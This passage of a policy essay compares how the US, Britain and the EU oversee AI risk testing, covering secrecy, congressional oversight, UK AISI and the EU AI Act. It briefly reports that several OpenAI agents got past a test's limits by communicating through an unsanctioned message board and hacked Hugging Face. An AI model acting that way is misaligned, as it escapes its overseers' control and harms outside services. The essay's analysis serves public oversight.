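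The case was still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the members. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that days later a panel of that court was considering removals from two small boards in light of the new precedent.

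The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to limit a president's control over agencies after *Slaughter*. This could work for a regulator, because a president who dismissed opponents might be left with an agency that couldn't issue any rules. But quorum rules increase a president's control over a watchdog like the Board, because a president can stop its investigations by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum.

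### What judges get to hear

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves certain kinds of surveillance in secret, knows more about the NSA than any other court. But the government needs no warrant to test a model that a developer has handed over, so the court would never rule on whether the model is too dangerous.

Ordinary federal courts can hear challenges to AI decisions, but plaintiffs first have to show that the decision harmed them. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups believed that the NSA was probably intercepting their calls with foreign contacts under Section 702. The justices ruled five to four that they could not sue, partly because they couldn't prove the interception. A company whose model the NSA wrongly designated might meet the requirement if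 the label reduced its sales. A hospital would find it much harder to show that hackers had attacked it with a model that the NSA had wrongly let through. Judges also defer heavily to officials on national security.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, summarises her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* in an essay for Just Security. The first box is classification, which hides national security decisions from the public. The second is AI, because even the people who use a model often can't tell why it produced a particular answer. When an agency uses AI in secret work, such as finding targets in drone footage, its own staff can't fully explain a decision that is already hidden from outsiders.

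Since the public can't check secret decisions, Deeks looks for "surrogates" who can do it on the public's behalf. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She adds foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies, all of which sometimes know about secret work and have something the government needs. But she acknowledged in a lecture that "none provides comprehensive oversight", and that Congress and the courts mostly react to events (described in Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

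The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, gives her reasons for thinking AI weakens these checks. A lawyer can ask an official what he considered before approving a raid, but can't question an algorithm in the same way, and may not be able to trace the data a contractor used to train it. Engineers gain influence and lawyers lose it, because engineers decide which outcomes a system should favour. Members of Congress have often struggled to understand complicated technology even when they had access to the secret programme. And when a system makes a serious mistake, responsibility may be spread among its developers, the agency that bought it and the officer who relied on it.

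Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI. Some of her arguments apply better than others to an agency that instead judges a private company's model.

The point about engineers applies almost unchanged to decisions about AI risk, because whoever designs a test influences which models officials will call dangerous. A lawyer who checks the paperwork probably won't notice that influence. Congress's trouble with technology extends to AI as well.

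Deeks's argument about unexplained decisions applies less well to model reviews, because people make the decision and can give a reason for it even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. They could adequately explain a designation by saying that the model solved 85 of their 100 tasks. It is still hard to establish whether that score measures anything that matters outside the laboratory. Deeks's argument would fully apply if officials began to rely on AI systems to design or grade the tests.

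In one respect, judging AI models should be easier to oversee than using them. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a largely favourable book review, Patel (2025) doubts that Congress could simply copy its covert action rules for AI, because those rules assume actions that officials can report one at a time. A battlefield AI system may run all day and influence thousands of small choices. But designating a covered frontier model is a single act with a date and a responsible official, and the NSA could report it to a committee in one page.

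Companies are also a different sort of surrogate here. Patel thinks they are unlikely to restrain agencies that buy AI, since they want the contracts and dislike regulation. When an agency restricts a company's product, the company has a strong reason to object, as Anthropic did, but it has no such reason to object to a threshold that is too lax.

### Patrols and fire alarms

In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress can oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative by examining a sample of what an agency does, through hearings, studies and inspections. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and complain to agencies, courts or Congress itself, and it steps in when someone reports a problem.

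McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols. They were replying to critics who saw little patrolling and concluded that Congress neglected oversight. Members who patrol spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody, and because they see only a sample, they will miss some that do. With alarms, the people affected do the searching at their own expense, and a member who responds gets credit from a grateful voter.

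All of this depends on the affected people knowing that something has happened. Anthropic's customers noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, and one of them soon sued. When an assessment is secret, even the developer may not learn the result, because under the June order officials inform developers only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). People put at greater risk because a dangerous model passed the assessment will almost certainly not hear about it.

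If no one raises an alarm about an intelligence agency, Congress has to look for problems itself, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has found that it does this poorly. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), she argues that this has more to do with how Congress works than with lazy or partisan members. A representative from a farming district arrives knowing something about agriculture, but very few members arrive knowing how an intelligence agency works, and they can't learn it from the newspapers. When she wrote, House rules limited most members of the intelligence committee to eight years, so many had to leave at about the time they had become good at the work. The Senate had a similar limit until 2004.

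Members of the intelligence committees also have little incentive to oversee the agencies closely. Few voters choose a candidate for their work on intelligence, few interest groups follow the subject, and a member who discovers something usually can't talk about it. The committees' power over money is limited too, because they authorise spending but the appropriations committees provide it. An agency that gets a difficult question from one committee may find the other friendlier.

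Her evidence predates the current interest in AI. AI companies, safety organizations and civil liberties groups now lobby Congress constantly, and voters have used AI products, so a member could expect some credit for asking about AI tests. Several members have already asked about CAISI's missing reports. But the problem of expertise is probably worse now, because a member of an intelligence committee would have to learn about AI evaluation as well as the NSA.

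### The case that someone is always watching

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. He ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, where he withdrew legal opinions that had permitted brutal interrogation. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that many people were watching the president after 2001 and that, despite the secrecy, the presidency faced closer scrutiny than in earlier wars.

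Goldsmith thought pressure from inspectors, reporters, lawyers and courts had forced real changes, and he had good examples. The CIA's own inspector general wrote a damaging report on its interrogation programme in 2004, and reporters revealed the agency's secret prisons the following year. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay won a series of cases in the Supreme Court. Inside the agencies, officials had to get legal approval for operations that their predecessors had simply carried out. Goldsmith thought this pressure also helped explain why President Obama kept many of George W. Bush's policies once lawyers, judges and Congress had given them a firmer legal basis.

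Some of this applies to AI, since leaks revealed parts of the unpublished framework and the text of the Anthropic letter. But Goldsmith was describing the watchers as they were in 2012, and since then one president has dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night and left the civil liberties board without a quorum.

### Phone records and the 2013 disclosures

The surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed in June 2013 are a fair test of both views, because nearly every overseer was involved at some point. The best known programme covered domestic phone records. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began collecting them in bulk on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with the surveillance court's approval. Like the British data collected under section 94, the records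 did not include what people said.

The watchers Goldsmith describes were at work throughout the programme. More than a dozen judges renewed it over seven years, and the intelligence committees received briefings. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the surveillance court that the NSA had been breaking the rules. Every day the agency was comparing new records with a watch list of 17,835 phone numbers and other identifiers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Walton, who sat on the court and later ruled on the Board's dismissed members, restricted the NSA's access to the data until it had fixed the problem.

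The insiders found and corrected a serious violation, but they never settled in public whether the government should be collecting everyone's phone records at all. The court issued a full written opinion on why Section 215 allowed the programme only after the leak, in August 2013. In 2011, Ron Wyden, a senator on the intelligence committee, said the public would be angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining what he meant. That year, the House intelligence committee didn't share a Justice Department paper about the programme with other members before they voted to renew the law.

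After the leak, things moved much faster. The ACLU was a customer of the phone company named in a leaked court order, so it could now show that the programme affected it, and it sued. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had got its first full-time chairman only a month before the disclosures. In January 2014 it reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and a majority of three to two found that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection the next month.

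Goldsmith could fairly reply that leaks are part of his system, and that this one worked. But the leak came seven years after the court first approved the programme, and depended on one man's willingness to risk prison. The other watchers had kept the NSA closer to its rules but had not given outsiders a chance to dispute those rules. On that point, McCubbins and Schwartz's logic explains the case better, since the alarms started working once people knew about the programme.

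The disclosures also led the intelligence agencies to publish annual figures on how they use their main surveillance powers. According to Nextgov, FBI searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Because the figures are public, anyone can ask why they changed. No agency publishes an equivalent count of the AI models it has tested, designated or let through.

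### Legal, but is it sensible?

The existing overseers might all be satisfied with a decision about AI risk that was still reckless. Suppose the NSA scores models out of 100 and raises the threshold for review from 70 to 80, so that fewer models are reviewed. An inspector general could check that the director had consulted the officials named in the order. A judge could decide whether the director had the authority to raise the threshold. The Board, if it had a quorum and a remit, could ask what the testers did with any personal data.

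The law doesn't completely confine them to such questions. Inspectors general may examine whether a programme is effective, and the Board judged effectiveness when it found that the phone records had achieved very little. But the Board could study years of past investigations to see whether the programme had worked. A threshold for AI models depends on predictions about attacks that haven't happened, so anyone judging it would have to estimate how much harm models scoring between 70 and 80 could do, and then decide whether to accept that risk.

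The intelligence committees are the only overseers with both elected members and routine access to the NSA's secrets, so they are best suited to judging the decision. They would need help judging the risk estimate. GAO could provide that help for tests at the Commerce Department, but at the NSA its auditors would depend heavily on the agency's willingness to give them access.

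## How do Britain and the European Union hold their AI bodies to account?

American legislators who wanted to judge a hacking threshold would have to borrow technical expertise from GAO or from the NSA itself. Britain has the expertise but has been slow to give anyone power over developers. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The institute has no power to compel developers. European Union law lets officials fine developers and take models off the market.

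### A new name and a narrower remit

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was a command paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers present command papers to Parliament without needing a vote.

On 14 February 2025, while the Commons was in recess, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. On 24 February, the day the Commons returned, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of its Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The same day he told other members in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*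 (Kyle, 2025). A minister doesn't have to defend a written statement in the chamber. Kyle also needed no vote to change the institute's name or remit, because no statute had created it.

eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists the institute's partners after the change. They included the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends computer networks. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 ministers had promised that it would examine social harms such as bias alongside the most extreme risks.

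People disagreed about how much this mattered. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Kyle said the work would not change, though DSIT (2025) called the announcement a "reset" in its press release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

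Hogarth was probably right about what most of the staff were doing. The written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republished, also kept one of the broader safety concerns, that harm might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them.

Ministers took bias out of the remit of the government's own AI testers, but Parliament never decided who should take it on. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI.

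### Which department answers for it?

UK AISI still has no statute of its own. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give it legal powers. Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them. That October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, emphasized the institute's scientific research.

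The AI Security Institute's place in government became less clear after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In late November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. But Narayan now has roles in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, and the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Ministers have probably moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government.

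The move matters because most Commons committees scrutinise a particular department. The committee that covers the Cabinet Office specialises in the civil service and the constitution, while the members who know about AI sit on Onwurah's committee. So far, she has continued to question Narayan despite the move.

ABC News's comparison of the institute with its American counterpart implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year, which is large for such a body. Some of the institute's links with GCHQ are through its staff. According to *AI Security Institute*, an encyclopedia entry, Adam Beaumont, the interim director in early 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that the institute works with the national security community (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). GCHQ is an obvious place to recruit people who understand hacking. Hiring them makes it harder to tell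 the institute's work from GCHQ's, which affects who may see the records, but it does not turn the institute into an intelligence agency.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison works against him in one respect, because the law let the four inspectors enter a mill without the owner's consent. UK AISI has many more experts, but they test the models that developers choose to show them.

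### The promised AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but no AI bill followed. Ministers eventually turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and mainly concerns the computer security of essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers.

In May 2026 an MP asked whether the government would change the cyber bill to deal with AI models that are good at finding software flaws, according to Westminster Brief. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

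On 12 October the British government said it would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. It promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It tabled its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers will fill in the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

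Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects to the clause's breadth and timing. By her account, it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and punish those that refuse. It could apply to an American developer if a British energy company used the developer's model. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which members could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected it to receive a single day of real scrutiny.

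She slightly overstated the last point. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But MPs had finished going through the bill line by line long before then, and at this late stage they usually deal with many amendments in a few hours.

Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models. She cites research showing that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The British delays happened before the new clause, so they must have other causes, such as data protection law or the companies' own priorities.

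Secondary legislation carries a similar risk to section 94 of the Telecommunications Act, because Parliament would again approve a broad power and leave ministers to decide how to use it. But this time ministers must publish the regulations. MPs can reject them, though they usually can't amend them, and companies will have had a chance to comment on the drafts.

The human rights committee wanted much more, and its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Under parliamentary convention, the government has two months to reply to such a report, so it had until mid-November. A committee can criticize a late or evasive answer but can't compel ministers to legislate.

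### Who can ask questions, and who can see the papers

Onwurah's committee has asked the most specific questions. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She also asked why the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, could keep that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She gave Narayan two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish the response.

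Neal's study of committees found that this sort of parliamentary work was growing, and this case concerns a fairly technical matter. The government's October plans on incident reporting addressed many of the same issues. Her letter may have helped, but ministers were already considering new powers on the day she sent it, and the hacking incidents would have put pressure on any government.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, can examine whether UK AISI gives value for money. It has a legal right to see departments' papers, and it reports to the Public Accounts Committee. But the National Audit Act 1983 doesn't let it question the merits of a policy objective. It could find, for example, that the institute spends too much on computing, but not that ministers were wrong to drop bias from the remit.

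Anyone may ask for the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, because the Act covers government departments. Two exemptions matter most:

- **Section 23** covers information that came from GCHQ, MI5 or certain other security bodies, or that relates to them. It is absolute, so officials don't have to show that disclosure would do any harm or weigh the public interest.
- **Section 24** covers other information if withholding it is necessary to safeguard national security. Here officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure, and the Information Commissioner can review their decision.

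Suppose UK AISI, working alone, tests a model's hacking ability and writes a report. Officials who want to withhold it under section 24 must show that the public interest favours doing so. If the institute writes the report with the NCSC, part of GCHQ, much of it may fall under section 23, which has no public interest test. A department may also cite the two sections as alternatives, so that the person asking can't tell whether an intelligence agency was involved. Closer cooperation with GCHQ can therefore reduce the public's access to the institute's work even if no one decides to make the institute more secret.

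The American exemption for classified information is narrower than section 23 in one way, because it covers only records that officials have classified properly. Officials in both countries can also use exemptions for commercial secrets, which would probably cover much of what developers tell the testers.

### The committee that oversees GCHQ

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can see secret material, so it is the natural body to examine work that Onwurah's committee can't. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It can also look at other government security work, but only if that work appears in a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the prime minister. The memorandum names units in the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. It doesn't mention UK AISI, which was created about a decade later.

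The ISC can therefore ask GCHQ about the NCSC's part in a joint AI test but has no clear right to question the institute about the rest. Moving the institute to the Cabinet Office would not automatically give the ISC that right, because the memorandum covers only certain units there.

The committee complained about this sort of gap before AI testing became important. Successive governments gave security work, such as screening foreign investment in sensitive companies, to ordinary departments and declined to add it to the memorandum. Ministers answered that departmental committees could scrutinize this work. That is reasonable for most of it, but those committees don't routinely see classified evidence.

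In 2025 the ISC's chair, Lord Beamish, objected that the committee's staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees. He also warned that its funding had fallen badly behind the agencies' growth. If ministers added UK AISI to its remit without more money, the committee would have to take staff away from other inquiries.

### A security body that publishes

UK AISI's publication record is the best counterexample to the fear that security work must be secret. Its directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Downing Street published all four pages the next day (see its listing for the letter from the AI Security Institute, 2026).

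The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee that day, according to the Reuters story *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) in The Straits Times.

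The letter suited Burnham, who wants the G20 countries to agree on AI when Britain hosts their summit in 2027. Publishing a finding that embarrassed ministers would be a harder test of openness. Still, he gave a committee of MPs the experts' conclusion and their doubts about it. Anyone can now compare his policy with their advice.

The AI Security Institute also publishes technical work, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and a study in the journal *Science* of how AI models persuade people. In a study on its website, it compared the hacking ability of open and closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

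That comparison is relevant to the American framework, which reportedly leaves out open models. A British reader can use it to argue that open models need more attention, but an American making the same argument can't see why officials left those models out.

But the institute chooses what to publish. It has no statutory duty to release its results, and it keeps no public register of every model it has tested, what it found and whether the developer fixed the problem. It is sensible to withhold some findings, such as a working method for making a biological weapon. Keeping the list of tested models secret is harder to justify on safety grounds. Without a full register, outsiders can't tell whether the published results are typical, or whether a developer released a model despite a warning. Ministers could also tell the institute to stop publishing, just as American officials reportedly told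 CAISI to pause its reports.

### The European law and its exclusion

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves national security to the member states because the EU's founding treaties make it their sole responsibility. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. A private contractor that builds a surveillance tool only for a country's intelligence agency is therefore exempt, as is the agency.

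The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells a chatbot to the public and an intelligence agency also uses it, the company must still follow the Act for its civilian product. The exclusion doesn't cover ordinary police work, although the Act gives police some separate exceptions.

EU courts have sometimes reviewed national security measures. In October 2020, while Britain was still bound by EU law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Britain's section 94 programme. It held that EU privacy law applied when a government ordered phone companies to hand data to its security agencies, and that the law forbade indiscriminate orders of this kind. Lawmakers wrote the AI Act's national security exclusion later and in broad terms, so it may leave less room for a similar ruling about AI. Civil liberties groups opposed the exclusion partly for that reason, fearing that governments would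 label whatever they didn't want examined as national security.

Despite the exclusion, the EU still regulates the risks that American officials treat as matters of national security. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons. The responsible body is the AI Office, a civilian part of the European Commission.

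The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed in 2024. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is similarly capable. A developer may argue against designation and ask for a reassessment later, and the Commission must publish a list of the designated models. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months. Politicians can therefore debate the kind of technical adjustment that theorists of routine security work expect to escape political scrutiny.

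The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test its model, including with outside experts. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The main change in 2026 came on 2 August, when these enforcement powers took effect. Developers had already had these duties for a year, but the Commission could not fine them for breaking the rules until then. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, chiefly to delay its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The amendments would also give the AI Office more direct control over some products that developers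 build on their own models. Four months of enforcement is too short to show how firmly the Commission will act, particularly against American companies, whose government objects to European regulation.

### Who wrote the code of practice?

The Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the law.

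Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

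The code drew criticism from both sides. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying in Brussels, complained that the big developers got their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. Copyright holders thought the code did too little for them. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

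The complaint about access is serious, and the Act itself encouraged the imbalance. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up the code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Officials had a practical reason for the extra meetings, since developers know most about how their models work and could refuse to sign. Research on American rulemaking also found that businesses dominate consultations that are formally open to everyone.

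Another weakness is that no public draft appeared in the four months between the third draft and the final code, when companies and governments were applying strong pressure. Outsiders could see the last changes only once the code was final, too late to object to them. Even so, a small charity could read three drafts of the European code, whereas the American framework is still secret.

### Comparing the three on the five tests

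| Test | United States: NSA framework and BIS letter | Britain: UK AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An order that names no statute, and disputed export powers | No statute; new powers for ministers in the cyber bill | The AI Act |
| Published reasons | Framework withheld, letter leaked | Much research, all of it by choice | Public rules and a required list of designated models |
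| Prior objection | Mostly selected companies | None on the renaming, little on the new clause | Three public drafts of the code, with better access for developers |
| Independent access to evidence | Very little | Auditors and committees, with a gap for secret work | Outside experts and judges |
| Reversal | Mainly by the executive | By ministers, though test results bind nobody | By the courts |

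The EU has the strongest formal safeguards but the least experience of using its powers. Britain's position partly reflects how little UK AISI can do. The institute's test results bind nobody, so they need fewer safeguards than a decision to remove a product. The weak points in the table will matter more if ministers start restricting models on the institute's advice.

The comparison also suggests that a body with a security mission doesn't have to work in secret. UK AISI works with GCHQ and still publishes a good deal, and the AI Office deals with hacking and weapons risks under ordinary product law. But neither runs a secret threshold like the NSA's, so the comparison can't show how open they would be if they did.

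Both also depend on decisions made in Washington. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models. By October UK AISI was testing again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the Cabinet Office said followed work with developers and the US government. A British committee can ask Narayan what he did about the block, but it can't summon the American officials who imposed it. A European court also couldn't have annulled the June letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for its customers in Europe.

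## Which reforms would keep necessary secrets and still give the public a say?

Officials in Washington control both American and foreign access to the newest models, so reforms there would have the widest effect. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several competing bills, and think tanks had proposed changes that would not need a new law. Most of these reformers accept that the government has to keep some secrets about AI testing, but they disagree about which ones and about who should check the officials who keep them.

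### What needs to stay secret

In each case below, secrecy protects something fairly specific, and officials could usually publish a substitute.

| Secret | Reason to withhold it | What officials could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train models on them, and attackers could learn from them | The skills tested, with a few retired tasks |
| Details of a software flaw | Criminals could use it before anyone repairs it | A notice once a repair is available |
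| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards | The general rules for storing them |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would know where to look for access | The number of partners and the criteria for choosing them |

It is hard to find a similar reason for hiding the legal authority for a review, its maximum length, the route of appeal or the yearly totals. The criteria for coverage are mostly safe to publish too, but the exact threshold is harder to judge. A precise account of what a model must do to count as a covered frontier model might show a foreign intelligence service which attacks American officials worry about and which they have overlooked. Officials could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without help, and keep the score secret, though developers whose models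 fall near the threshold would still have to guess whether they were covered.

Yearly totals also have a drawback, because there are so few developers. If the NSA reported one restricted model in a year when only one company had postponed a launch, readers could work out which company it was. This would harm the company's reputation more than national security.

### Five questions and a public screen

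De Mooy's comparison with encryption controls helped to define the five tests. She also drew up five questions about the framework, which she thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer in full.

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
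4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

She would keep the classified tests but set a public threshold for which models undergo them. The threshold could be an amount of computing or a measured ability, and a developer could tell before it finished training a model whether to expect a review. She doesn't trust computing power alone, because later training can change a model's abilities at very little cost.

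Suppose the threshold for review is 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 10²⁴ to teach it to break into computers. The total is 9.1 × 10²⁵, so the model isn't reviewed, although the last 1% or so of the computing may have created most of the danger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills in Congress, would not have caught this model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version counted substantial modifications towards the same 10²⁶ threshold, but a modification this small leaves the total below it.

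De Mooy would therefore combine the screen with tests of dangerous abilities and checks for changes after training, and would consider how widely a developer plans to release the model. This is sensible, though a small company would find it harder to apply than a single number. A public test of ability also gives developers a reason to keep a model's score just below the threshold, so the NSA would need to spot-check some models that fell short of the screen.

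More contentiously, she wants a fixed maximum period for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it and state their reasons. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

Without release by default, officials can restrict a model just by not finishing the review. But if testers find something alarming on day 29 of a 30-day review, officials need a usable legal power by day 31. The obvious one at present is the export control law that most lawyers thought was a poor fit for the Anthropic letter. Release by default also makes more sense for models that stay on a company's servers, where officials can correct a mistake later. If a company plans to put a model's weights online, requiring approval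 first would be safer.

De Mooy points out that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August and that officials had published no criteria for getting it. She would give restricted developers a written explanation with only narrow redactions, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different government authority. The office that imposed a restriction would probably uphold it on appeal.

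She proposes giving the public yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and prompt notice of any restriction. If officials failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would hear of it, and repeated failures would end the scheme unless legislators renewed it. The expiry matters most, because President Trump has shown how easily he can dismiss inspectors general. The expiry would have to be in a statute, since a president can rewrite his own framework.

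### Four bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, is the oldest of the four. It would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its core provisions on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte's formal support.

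The other two are only days old. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Who would test models | What developers would have to do | Stronger state laws |
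|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, if developers volunteer | Disclose safety information and undergo outside audits | Suspended for three years if they specifically regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards | Kept |
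| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Kept |

The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR acts would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. They say the MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current approach into a formal licensing system. That would improve accountability, because a company refused a licence would have a decision to challenge.

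**Notice and comment.** The SAFE AI Act's safety standards would be binding rules from a civilian agency, so they would normally go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, as would general licensing rules under the MONITOR Act. The FRONTIER Act gives the public less to comment on because it sets no binding federal standards, and the voluntary testing in the Great American AI Act requires no rule. Congress can waive notice and comment with one clause, as it did for export controls, so that exemption is the first thing to look for in any final text.

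Comments would matter most for CAISI's power under the SAFE AI Act to require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a large decision could look like a technical adjustment by a testing office, a risk that scholars of routine security work warn about. If CAISI had to set the bounds by published rule, legislators and researchers could dispute them before they took effect.

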